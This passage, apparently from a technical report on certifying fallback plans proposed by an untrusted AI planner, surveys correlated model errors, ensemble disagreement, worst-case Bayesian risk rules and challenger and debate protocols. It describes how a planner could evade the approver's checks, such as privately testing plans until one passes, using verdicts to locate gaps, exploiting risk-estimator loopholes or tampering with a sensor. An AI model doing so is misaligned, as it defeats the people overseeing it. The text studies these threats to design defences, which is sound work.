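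Critics blamed the result on careless development. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, pointed to a later NASA study of 20 programs that also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. They added that two faults need not look alike to cause failures on the same input. But their figures also show that redundancy helped, since the average program failed on 7 inputs in 10,000 and groups of three failed on about 4 in 100,000. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analyzed the faults and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent correlated failures.

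Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI programmers, using five coding agents, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. These 48 programs failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 were expected. Many made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three points, although a smaller circle may enclose them. Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

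Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but not those that two or more shared.

Another study suggests that the choice of language model matters more than the programming language or the prompt. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among three solutions achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 27% when all three came from the same model. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is a concern for an approver because a fallback usually matters in unusual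 conditions.

### Do different providers help?

If an approver asks an AI system to write the second model, or to judge the first, that system may repeat the first model's mistakes even if it comes from a different company than the planner. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared language models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. After the researchers allowed for other factors such as accuracy, models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly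 stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They measured similarity by how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Models used as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. An AI reviewing the supplied world model could likewise be too generous if it is similar to the planner.

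More recent systems show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56 on average. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula above gives 7.4 for judges that are wrong 8% of the time. Across all six leading models in the study, errors correlated at 0.42 between providers and 0.40 within one provider, so changing provider made no useful difference.

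Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one reduced the correlation to 0.07, which looks like a solution but is less of one than it seems. For models that miss with different probabilities *p* and *q*, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = *pq* + ρ√[*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)]

The leading models were wrong on 11% of the questions on average, and the small ones on 34%. Two leading models would then both be wrong on about 5.5% of questions and disagree on 11%. A leading model and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8% and disagree on about 35%. A small model is a poor substitute for a coarse braking range because it is often wrong in either direction, while the braking range is nearly always wrong on the cautious side.

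The highest correlation comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), in which three models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors correlated at 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. Part of this correlation arises because the models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. For example, two forecasters who always say 50% make identical errors on every question.

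*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) studied estimates of quantities, which are closer to a braking rate. All fifteen small models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After the researchers removed that trend, different models' errors on the same question still correlated at 0.60–0.69, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. Taking thirty estimates from a model instead of a single estimate reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%.

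Using different providers therefore helps a little in some studies and not at all in others. None suggests that changing the provider is enough to make errors independent.

### Models of physical systems

Most of this evidence concerns answers to questions, and none of it measures how often two world models both fail to show that the fallback has been lost. The correlation of 0.5 in the example is illustrative. It might be lower for a braking model built from the approver's own measurements, because two sets of brake tests need not share any data, while language models share much of their training text.

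Weather forecasting offers some evidence on whether differently designed models of a physical system make the same errors. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten AI weather models with very different designs, trained mainly on the same historical data. Their errors in predicting large-scale airflow correlated at about 0.51 one day ahead and 0.60 seven days ahead. Some of this correlation comes from unpredictability in the weather that no model could remove, and such unpredictability matters much less over a few seconds of braking. But the models also tended to underestimate extreme heat and cold, and the error was larger for more extreme events. Two braking models trained mostly on ordinary roads could similarly both underestimate the stopping distance on a very slippery one.

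Epidemic forecasts show a similar pattern. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) calculated that averaging 28 models of COVID-19 cases would have reduced the error by 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, but the actual reduction was 34%.

By contrast, Sorokin and colleagues found that separately built driving simulators often gave different verdicts, so a second simulator can expose quirks in the first. Their study doesn't show how often all three simulators are wrong together, because it treated agreement among them as the truth and never tested the vehicle on a road.

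### Repeated submission

The risk of approving a bad plan grows with each submission, as it does with repeated rounds of testing. If each bad plan has an independent 0.005 chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 100 passes is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. The approver therefore has to count rejections and limit them. A limit of ten submissions keeps the total risk just under 5%.

The count has to cover every copy of the planner. If 50 vehicles run the same planner and each may submit ten plans, a fault in that planner could lead to 500 bad submissions, and the chance that at least one passes is about 92%. Minor edits and new route names shouldn't reset the count. When the planner reaches the limit, the vehicle can wait in its safe state or use an already approved route while a person examines the rejected plans. If the plans keep passing in the supplied model but failing in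 the second at the same kind of place, the supplied model probably has a gap there or the second model is too strict.

Real submissions are not independent attempts. Resubmitting an unchanged plan to a model that gives repeatable results produces the same verdict. But a planner that learns from the verdicts can do much better than chance. For example, if it knows that the second model's speed limit for a road is between 10 and 20 m/s, it can find the limit to within 0.01 m/s in ten submissions by halving the interval each time.

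This is harmless if the second model's range is sound, because every speed below the limit is then safe, but if the second model has a gap, the verdicts guide the planner towards it. Even an honest planner can be led there if it revises its plan after each rejection. Telling the planner exactly where the fallback failed makes honest corrections easier, but it also makes the gap easier to find. The approver may therefore prefer to give detailed reasons to the people responsible for the planner and only the verdict to the planner.

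Limiting submissions works only if the planner can't run the second model, or a close copy of it, on its own. If it can, it may test bad plans privately until one passes, which takes 200 attempts on average if each has a 0.005 probability of passing. It then submits only that plan, so the approver sees no rejections.

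## Using disagreement within an ensemble as a warning

Building a second model separately takes time and expertise. An easier way to look for gaps is to train several models for the same task, called an *ensemble*, and compare their predictions. The predictions should agree where the training data show how the vehicle brakes, and differ where the data don't, because there they are guesses. Disagreement can therefore warn the approver about a stretch of road before anyone has tested the brakes there.

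### Measuring disagreement

The members of an ensemble are usually trained on the same data and differ only in their random starting values. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each member predicts a bell curve over the next state. Training raises the probability that each member assigns to the observed next state, which makes the members' predictions more similar wherever there are data.

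The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures disagreement as the variance of the predictions around their average. If *f*ₖ is the prediction of member *k*, μ is the average prediction and there are *K* members, the disagreement about taking action *u* in state *z* is

*D*(*z*, *u*) = (1/*K*) Σ ‖*f*ₖ(*z*, *u*) − μ(*z*, *u*)‖²

If five members predict braking rates of 7.9, 8.0, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1 m/s² on a dry road, *D* is 0.004. If they predict 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9 m/s² on ice, *D* is 5.84.

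Variance has a weakness on surfaces such as loose gravel, where braking differs from one stop to the next however many tests anyone runs. Suppose one member predicts 7 m/s² on average and another 8. If both expect individual stops to scatter by only 0.2 m/s², they contradict each other. If both expect a scatter of 2 m/s², they are making almost the same prediction. The variance is 0.25 in both cases. A *divergence* compares the whole bell curves instead. For curves of equal width *s*, one such measure, the Jensen–Rényi divergence, is

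*D* = −ln[(1/*K*²) Σ exp(−(μᵢ − μⱼ)²/(4*s*²))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of members, including each member with itself. It gives 0.69 for the two narrow curves, close to the maximum for two members, and 0.03 for the wide ones.

### Rejecting, penalising or treating as failure

The simplest use of disagreement is to reject a plan if *D* exceeds a threshold at any step of the plan or its fallback.

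A planner can also subtract a multiple of *D* from a plan's predicted reward, as the algorithm MOPO does according to the survey *World Models* (2026). How much this helps depends on the task. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) scored plans by the average of three copies of a world model, with a penalty where the copies disagreed. On a block-pushing task, success rose from 89.6% with one copy to 92.0%. Scoring three times as many plans with a single copy achieved only 89.3%. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) tested penalties of several sizes on four tasks. Some sizes helped on three of the tasks, but every size hurt on the fourth.

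How the planner combines the members also matters. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) found that pessimistic combinations did far better than optimistic ones on a simulated walking robot whose run ends when it becomes unstable. The optimistic combinations favoured any plan that at least one member rated highly. An ensemble can also make planning worse. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), a simulated robot collided in 38% of episodes when it planned with a three-member ensemble and in 12–18% when it planned with a single model, although the ensemble predicted more accurately than two of the three single models.

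A penalty is of little use to an approver, because a large enough gain outweighs it. If uncertainty about the wet patch lowers a route's reward by the equivalent of ten seconds and the route saves fifteen, the planner still takes it. Treating uncertain states as failures rules out the route however much time it saves.

### The uncertainty-aware safety filter

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a system of this kind, UNISafe, for robots that rely on cameras. A world model compresses the images into an internal state and predicts how that state changes. A separate ensemble of five or ten small networks learns to predict the same changes, and the Jensen–Rényi divergence measures their disagreement. The system then replaces the safety margin *l*(*z*) with

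min{ *l*(*z*), κ(ε − *D*) }

where ε is the threshold and κ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative in a known failure and also wherever disagreement exceeds ε. Applying the recursion for *V* to this margin makes *V* negative in every state from which the robot can no longer avoid one or the other, so the filter steps in before the robot reaches unfamiliar ground. If even the fallback's next action is too uncertain, the robot halts and asks for help. A robot arm can do that, but a lorry at 20 m/s can't.

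The ensemble evaluates each step, not just the state it ends in, because a world model can predict a familiar state after an unfamiliar action. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, the training data never show a car entering a certain rectangle. When the world model simulates a plan that drives the car into the rectangle, it predicts that the car will jump back out to safe ground.

In one task, a robot arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. To set the disagreement threshold ε for this task, the team held back 100 recorded runs. For each run, they found the disagreement level that 95% of its steps stayed below, then set ε to the 96th smallest of these 100 levels. A new run of the same kind then has at least a 95% chance of keeping at least 95% of its steps under ε. This method, called conformal prediction, limits false alarms in familiar situations but not missed dangers, because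 the recorded runs contain no unfamiliar situations in which to count them.

The results for this task, over 1,000 starting positions in simulation, were as follows.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and uncertain states (variance) | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
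| Known failures and uncertain states (divergence) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Counting uncertain states as failures reduced the failure rate by a third compared with a filter that covered only known failures. Using variance reduced it slightly further but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished.

In a simpler test, a simulated car had only driven safely, so its data didn't include the dangerous area. UNISafe still identified 95% of the unsafe states, but this fell to 43% when the team raised the threshold by 0.3. In a third test, with a round obstacle, the car stayed safe from 82% of the hardest starting positions, up from 63% without the ensemble. Over all starting positions, however, the rate was 97% with the ensemble and 98% without it. The team also had to use the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the test area, where driving was unfamiliar but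 harmless. On a real robot playing Jenga, the filter reduced failures when the team replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower.

Seo and colleagues don't offer a certificate, and a 20% failure rate is far from one. They point out that a world model can be wrong even in familiar situations, and that their ensemble may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to a proof by building a tube of reachable states from the ensemble's predictions, but the tube contains the real vehicle only if the ensemble's uncertainty is large enough to cover its prediction error.

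### When every member is wrong

Five models trained only on dry-road data all predict about 8 m/s² on the wet patch, and all five are wrong by 3 m/s². Their variance there is about 0.004, the same as on a dry road. If road wetness is not among their inputs, they cannot distinguish the patch from dry road, and a hundred models would agree as closely as five.

If wetness is an input but was zero in every record, whether the members disagree on a wet road depends on how they were trained. The data never adjust the connections from that input, so the connections keep their random starting values and the members are likely to disagree. But many training methods also shrink all connections steadily towards zero, so the members stop responding to wetness and agree again. Cao and Bansal found an ensemble that stayed confident on a slippery surface.

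In Lu and colleagues' simple account, each member's error has a part that all members share and an individual part with typical size σ. Averaging *M* members shrinks the individual part to σ/√*M* and leaves the shared part unchanged. Disagreement also reflects only the individual part. Separately built models already share many of their errors, and members with the same data and design can be expected to share more. Lu and colleagues' argument favours mixing training methods over changing only the random start.

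Hansen and Wang provide the best evidence that disagreement works as a warning. One of their signals, the variance among predictions that a single model makes from different random noise, had a correlation of about 0.8 in magnitude with the size of the error. However, their test sequences came from tasks the model had trained on. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that disagreement ranked predictions by error only near the training data and did so less well further away, where an approver most needs the warning.

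### Imagined runs that return to familiar ground

Disagreement can also fade during a long prediction while the error grows. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Biased Dreams*, using two versions of the recurrent state-space model, the type of world model that UNISafe uses. The four simulated control tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a cheetah run, a one-legged robot hop and a two-legged robot run. For each task, they trained the model five times from different random starts, with an ensemble of five networks to predict its next internal state.

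For each trained model, they picked the ten starting states with the least disagreement and the ten with the most. They then had the model predict ten runs of 50 steps from each state without new observations. To measure the true error, they trained an extra output to translate the model's internal state into body positions. They then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the resulting positions with the predicted ones.

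The error grew over the imagined runs from both familiar and unfamiliar states, but disagreement did not grow with it. From familiar states, disagreement stayed low throughout. From unfamiliar states, it began high and soon fell to the same low level, while the predicted body drifted further from the real one. Plots of the internal states suggest that this happened because the imagined runs moved back towards regions that the training data covered well, whether or not the real body would have gone there. The model also predicted more reward than the actions earned, perhaps because the regions with the best coverage were those that a well-trained agent visits.

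For comparison, the team examined an ensemble that predicts body positions and speeds directly, on a similar cheetah task. When the ensemble started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, so the warning worked. An approver's braking model predicts speed and distance, so it is more like this ensemble than like a model of camera images.

Berger and colleagues call their plots qualitative and drew them only for the best training run on each task. The measured gap between error and disagreement is firmer evidence, since it comes from all five runs. Berger and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from how these models compress images. If so, a better measure of disagreement wouldn't remove the gap.

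Rejecting any plan with a step above the threshold would catch many of the runs that began in unfamiliar states, but not those that began in familiar ones and went wrong without any step exceeding it. When the model received a fresh observation before each prediction, it stayed accurate from familiar starts and recovered from unfamiliar ones. An approver can't supply these observations when checking a fallback that hasn't run yet, because they don't exist.

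### Who trains the members

If the supplier trains the ensemble, agreement among its members is no evidence that they are right, because the supplier can train them all to give the same false answer. The approver, or someone else independent of the supplier, has to train the members and choose their design and random starting values.

Choosing the data matters even more. If a supplier adds a few hundred invented records of wet braking at 8 m/s², even honestly trained members will all agree on that figure. Disagreement among members trained on the supplier's data can still show where records are missing, but not where they are false. The approver's own data must also cover the conditions in which the fallback may run, or at least record wetness and brake temperature, so that the members can differ over them.

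UNISafe's method would not suit a world model from an untrusted supplier, because its ensemble learns to predict the internal states of the model it checks. If those states leave out brake temperature, the ensemble's members never predict it and so can't disagree about it. The approver's ensemble should instead predict quantities that the approver can measure, such as speed and distance.

As with a second model, the planner must not be able to run the ensemble's members. Otherwise, it could search for plans on which the members agree but are all too optimistic.

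### The worst model that remains plausible

Averaging an ensemble's predictions can hide the one member that predicts a crash, just as it can with two separately built models. A stricter rule is to use the worst prediction among all models still plausible given the data.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) estimates risk from a list of models, each with an initial weight for how plausible it is before any data arrive. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The method then keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all heavier models. The estimated risk of an action is the highest probability of harm that any kept model gives.

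Suppose five models predict different braking rates on the next stretch of road:

- A: 8.0 m/s², weight 0.50
- B: 7.5 m/s², weight 0.25
- C: 7.0 m/s², weight 0.15
- D: 5.0 m/s², weight 0.08
- E: 3.0 m/s², weight 0.02

With α = 0.05, model D is kept because 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 0.98, and model E is dropped because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1. The permitted speed with 30 m clear ahead depends strongly on α.

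| Rule | Models kept | Braking rate used | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | All | 7.4 m/s² | 21.0 m/s |
| Worst case, α = 0.1 | A, B, C | 7.0 m/s² | 20.5 m/s |
| Worst case, α = 0.05 | A, B, C, D | 5.0 m/s² | 17.3 m/s |
| Worst case, α = 0.01 | All | 3.0 m/s² | 13.4 m/s |

If D is true, the plan approved at 20 m/s in the first two rows ends in a crash. Further dry-road records wouldn't help if all five models make the same predictions for dry roads, because each record would multiply every weight by the same number. A single braking test on the patch would help. If it measured 5.2 m/s² with a typical error of 0.5 m/s², D's weight would rise to 99.7%.

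Let *w* be the initial weight of the true model and δ the risk that the approver accepts. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ*w*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model is never dropped and the true probability of harm never exceeds the estimate. The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true model's weight doesn't rise on average as data arrive. The chance that this inverse ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. If it never grows that much, the true model's weight stays at or above δ*w*, which is more than α, so the model is kept.

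This bound holds for every action and every moment at once, so a planner gains nothing by searching for the action where the estimate is weakest or by resubmitting plans. But if D is true and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004. The rule then keeps all five models and limits the vehicle to 13.4 m/s, although 17.3 m/s would be safe.

The bound also requires the true model to be on the list with a weight above zero. A list of five dry-road models fails this requirement, and its worst case is still about 8 m/s². Adding a model that predicts 3 m/s² everywhere wouldn't protect the approver for long, because dry-road records would soon contradict it and sharply reduce its weight. A model that predicts 8 m/s² on dry roads and 3 m/s² on wet ones would keep its weight until someone braked on a wet road.

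Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a small game in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten actions and the game ends in an explosion if the reward is too high. With small α, the rule rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare, but the agent collected little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it performed much like a rule that averaged over the models, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Nobody has bounded how many harmless actions the strict rule rejects.

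The rule can help somewhat with the frozen brake gauge. One model might predict harm when brake pressure is lost, and another only when the gauge shows a loss. As long as the gauge works, the data can't distinguish them, so the rule keeps both if α is small enough. If the first model also classifies tampering with the gauge as harm, the rule can block the first attempt to tamper with it.

### A pessimistic agent

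Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply similar caution to the planner itself. Their agent adds models in order of plausibility until their combined weight exceeds a share β, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. It chooses one policy for all the models, as an approver must choose one fallback. With β = 0.95, it would consider models A to D. The agent may let a mentor, which can be a person or a policy known to be safe, choose the action when the mentor might do much better or when every option has a worst case of zero.

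Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before, such as restarting the brake controller on the move. For each such event, the agent's set of models includes a twin of the true model that is identical until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever after. No data can tell the two apart beforehand, so the twin's weight remains a fixed fraction *c* of the true model's. While the twin is among the models considered, causing the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor. If the true model starts with weight *w*, the probability that the agent never causes the event before it has a precedent is at least

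1 − (1 − β)/(*cw*)

If *c* is 0.1 and *w* is 0.01, a 95% guarantee requires a β of 0.99995. A period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can raise *w*, which lowers the required β.

The agent avoids harmless new things for the same reason it avoids dangerous ones, unless the mentor tries them first. Cohen and Hutter prove that it still does at least as well as the mentor in the long run and asks for help less and less often. The proof assumes that the true model is in the set, but nobody can compute the weights for a set broad enough to make this plausible.

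An approver can't assume that an untrusted planner is pessimistic in this way, so it has to apply the worst-case rule itself, probably with a neural network that estimates the weights and the risk. The bound doesn't cover that network's errors, and a planner can search for them. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, asking how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator.

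## Asking a second AI to find where the fallback fails

A worst-case rule rejects a plan if any plausible model predicts a crash, but somebody has to think of that model first. The approver can give this job to a *challenger*, a second AI system rewarded for showing where the fallback fails. The challenger can put all its effort into finding one bad spot instead of covering the whole segment, as the approver's own tests must.

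### How a challenge works

The planner commits to a plan, a certificate and a supplied model. The challenger then has a fixed time to submit an objection, which names a point on the plan, a world model that fits the known data, and the failure that this model predicts if the fallback starts at that point. For the freight vehicle, the objection might be that the road is wet 310 m into the segment and the brakes slow the vehicle there at only 5 m/s². The vehicle would then need 40 m to stop from 20 m/s but have only 30 m.

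The approver can check most of this with little effort. It looks up whether the plan passes that point at 20 m/s, compares the challenger's model with the existing braking records, and runs the fallback in that model to see whether the vehicle crashes. The approver rejects any objection that fails one of these checks. An objection, like a certificate, can be easy to check even when it is hard to find, so the approver doesn't have to trust the challenger.

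The remaining question is whether the vehicle can brake at 8 m/s² or only 5 m/s² at that point. A test vehicle driven there at 5 m/s and braked will stop in about 1.6 m if the planner is right and 2.5 m if the challenger is right, and nobody is in danger either way. However, tyres can grip a wet road less well at higher speeds. A result of 5 m/s² therefore upholds the objection, but a result of 8 m/s² refutes it only if the approver has reason to think that the same rate holds at 20 m/s.

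Even if the challenger's model must fit the known data, it can still predict failures that no existing record rules out. For example, a model in which the brakes work perfectly until tomorrow and then fail fits all past records. If the approver accepted such objections, the challenger could block any plan. The approver can avoid this by accepting only objections that a practical test could refute, or models from a set it has agreed to in advance.

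The challenger's reward should depend on the result of the test, not on how convincing the objection sounds. Suppose the challenger gains *R* if the test confirms its objection and loses *C* if not. An objection with probability *p* of being right then earns *pR* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average, which is positive when *p* is above *C*/(*R* + *C*). If *R* is 19 times *C*, the challenger gains on average by raising any objection it thinks has more than a 5% chance of being right. A larger reward encourages the challenger to report less likely dangers, but the approver then has to run more tests.

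A challenger can also introduce a variable that the supplied model leaves out, such as brake temperature. Driving a test vehicle down the route's long descent and then braking can settle that objection.

### Refereed learning

In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) worked out how much a verifier gains from two competing provers when it must choose between two models. Their motivating example is two models that predict how proteins interact, where checking one prediction can mean making the proteins and imaging them. When the task is certifying a fallback, the approver is the verifier, and the planner and the challenger are the provers, each defending its own model. Suppose each model predicts whether the vehicle can stop within 30 m from a given state. A model's *loss* is the probability that its prediction is wrong for a state drawn from a known distribution.

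The *disagreement set* contains every state for which the two models give different answers, so a measurement there always counts against one of them. In all other states the models are right or wrong together, so a measurement can't show which is better. If the models differ only on the wet patch, almost no random drives will help the approver choose between them.

Let *a* be the probability that only the better model is wrong, *b* the probability that only the worse one is, and *c* the probability that both are. Their losses are *a* + *c* and *b* + *c*. If the worse model's loss is more than 1 + ε times the better one's, then

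*b* > (1 + ε)*a* + ε*c* ≥ (1 + ε)*a*

Within the disagreement set, the better model is therefore wrong in a fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of cases, which is less than 1/(2 + ε). For ε = 1 this is under a third, and taking the majority result of 25 random measurements from the set identifies the better model more than 95% of the time. The number of measurements needed grows roughly as 1/ε² when ε is small, but it doesn't depend on how rare the disagreements are.

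Drawing a random sample from the set is harder, because the approver would rarely find a disputed state by searching at random, and either prover could offer only the states that favour its own model. Canetti and colleagues solve this by letting each prover check the other's counting. Suppose a segment has 1,024 positions, and the planner says that the models disagree at 3 of them, 1 in the first half and 2 in the second. If the true number is 40, at least one of the half-counts is false, and the challenger says which. The planner then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds only one position is left, and the approver runs both models there to check the planner's claim. A million positions would take 20 rounds. The provers also swap roles, and the planner checks the challenger's count.

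Once the approver knows that there are 40 disputed positions, it picks a random number from 1 to 40, say 17, and asks for the 17th disputed position in road order. It checks the answer by using the same method to confirm that there are 16 disputed positions before that one.

The approver can leave nearly all the measurements to the provers as well. It asks both for each result and accepts it if they agree. The first time they disagree, it takes the measurement itself, learns which prover lied and believes only the other one from then on, so it makes at most one measurement of its own. With high probability, it still ends up with a model whose loss is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model. With a single prover, the approver would have to measure almost every state to get similar precision.

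This argument assumes that repeating a measurement gives the same answer. Brake test results vary, so the approver would have to treat results within some tolerance as agreeing, and a dishonest prover could skew its figures within that tolerance.

If the models predict stopping distances instead of answering yes or no, the guarantee weakens to a loss of at most 3 + ε times the better model's. The approver then has to sample states in proportion to how far apart the predictions are. If one model predicts 25 m and the other 40 m, their errors add up to at least 15 m whatever the true distance is, so a measurement there reveals more than one where the predictions differ by a few centimetres.

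### What the approver and the provers must be able to do

Even with two provers, the approver still needs to choose where to measure. Canetti and colleagues prove that an approver who receives only randomly drawn measurements needs on the order of 1/η of them to keep the chosen model's loss within η of the better one's. Suppose the models differ in a single state that is drawn with probability η, and the lying prover behaves exactly as an honest one would if its own model were true. The approver can't tell which prover is lying until that state comes up. The same bound holds if the approver can choose its measurements but can't look up how likely each state is. An approver with only a log of past drives therefore can't follow up an objection about a rare state, because that takes a test vehicle it can send to a particular spot.

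If the provers can run the models but not look inside them, they may have to try a large share of all possible inputs to find where the models disagree. With 60-bit inputs, there are about 10¹⁸ possibilities. Reading the models' code doesn't help in general. Canetti and colleagues show how to turn a logical formula into two models that disagree somewhere only if some assignment of values makes the formula true. Computer scientists believe that deciding whether such an assignment exists takes exponential time in the worst case.

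The work is manageable if each model depends on only a few inputs. With ten yes-or-no inputs per model, the provers have to go through at most about a million combinations. A challenger could therefore thoroughly search a simple braking equation, but not a large network that takes camera images as input.

### From the better model to a safe fallback

Refereed learning selects the model with the lower average loss, which can be the wrong one for a fallback. Suppose the challenger's model gives 5 m/s² on every road, which is right on the wet patch but wrong almost everywhere else. The approver would choose the supplied model, and the vehicle would crash. So the approver should ask whether this segment contains a failing state, not which model is better overall. The counting is then unnecessary too, because the planner claims in its certificate that there are no failing states, and the challenger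 only has to name one.

The more accurate of the two models may still be too inaccurate to use for certification. If the true braking deceleration on the patch is 5 m/s², the supplied model gives 8, and the challenger's gives 7, the challenger's model is closer. But it predicts a stop from 20 m/s in 28.6 m, so the plan passes under both models.

Canetti and colleagues also assume that the approver can measure the truth at the disputed point. This is impossible if the dispute is about tomorrow's rain. In other cases the test itself would do the harm, for example if the dispute is about whether a loaded trailer tips over in a bend at 20 m/s. The approver can sometimes measure a cause instead, for example by tilting the trailer on a platform until it starts to tip, but it then relies on another model to predict from that angle whether the trailer tips over in the bend. If the dispute is about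 the frozen brake gauge, reading the gauge again would wrongly favour the planner, so the approver would have to fit a second gauge that the planner can't affect.

When no test is possible, the approver has to decide whether the challenger must prove that the fallback fails or the planner must prove that it works. If the burden is on the challenger, the planner can route its plans through states that nobody can test. If it is on the planner, any untestable objection stops the vehicle. Stopping is usually the less harmful mistake for a vehicle that can wait at a checkpoint. It might not be for an aircraft running low on fuel, so the approver would need to settle such disputes before take-off.

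Finally, the theorem assumes that at least one prover follows the protocol. Canetti and colleagues suggest that such protocols often seem to work even when both provers pursue their own, opposing interests. They cite a related protocol, in commercial use for outsourced computing, that uses payments to encourage competing providers to be truthful. Since the approver can't assume that the planner is honest, the procedure depends on the challenger trying to expose any dishonesty.

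### Experiments with competing AI systems

Experiments have mostly tested a simpler arrangement called *debate*, in which a judge reads the arguments of competing AI systems and decides who is right. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) reports an early comparison of protocols. GPT-4o mini, the verifier, had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After training, every protocol did better than a verifier working alone. Questioning one prover over several rounds and questioning two provers separately worked best, each raising accuracy by around 11%.

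The programs that the verifier misjudges every time matter more to an approver than the average. Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test case ten times and counted the cases the verifier always got wrong. The pair of provers did best on this measure too, and debate did particularly well after a change to the training method. But the verifier still got some cases wrong in all ten runs, and Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the methods as a guarantee of safety.

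With stronger models, the benefit depends on both the critic and the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic agree or disagree, and a weaker model judge the solution. Compared with letting the proposer argue its case alone, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7–16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tended to summarise its remarks instead of checking them. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps once the judge is capable enough.

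Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. This suits the challenger procedure, where one specific objection leads directly to a test.

A human approver might gain more from a debate, but not enough to rely on it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, but it didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one side. When AI models were the judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's appeared to fall from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. The human result is the clearest evidence in favour of debate,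 yet people still chose the wrong statement about 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

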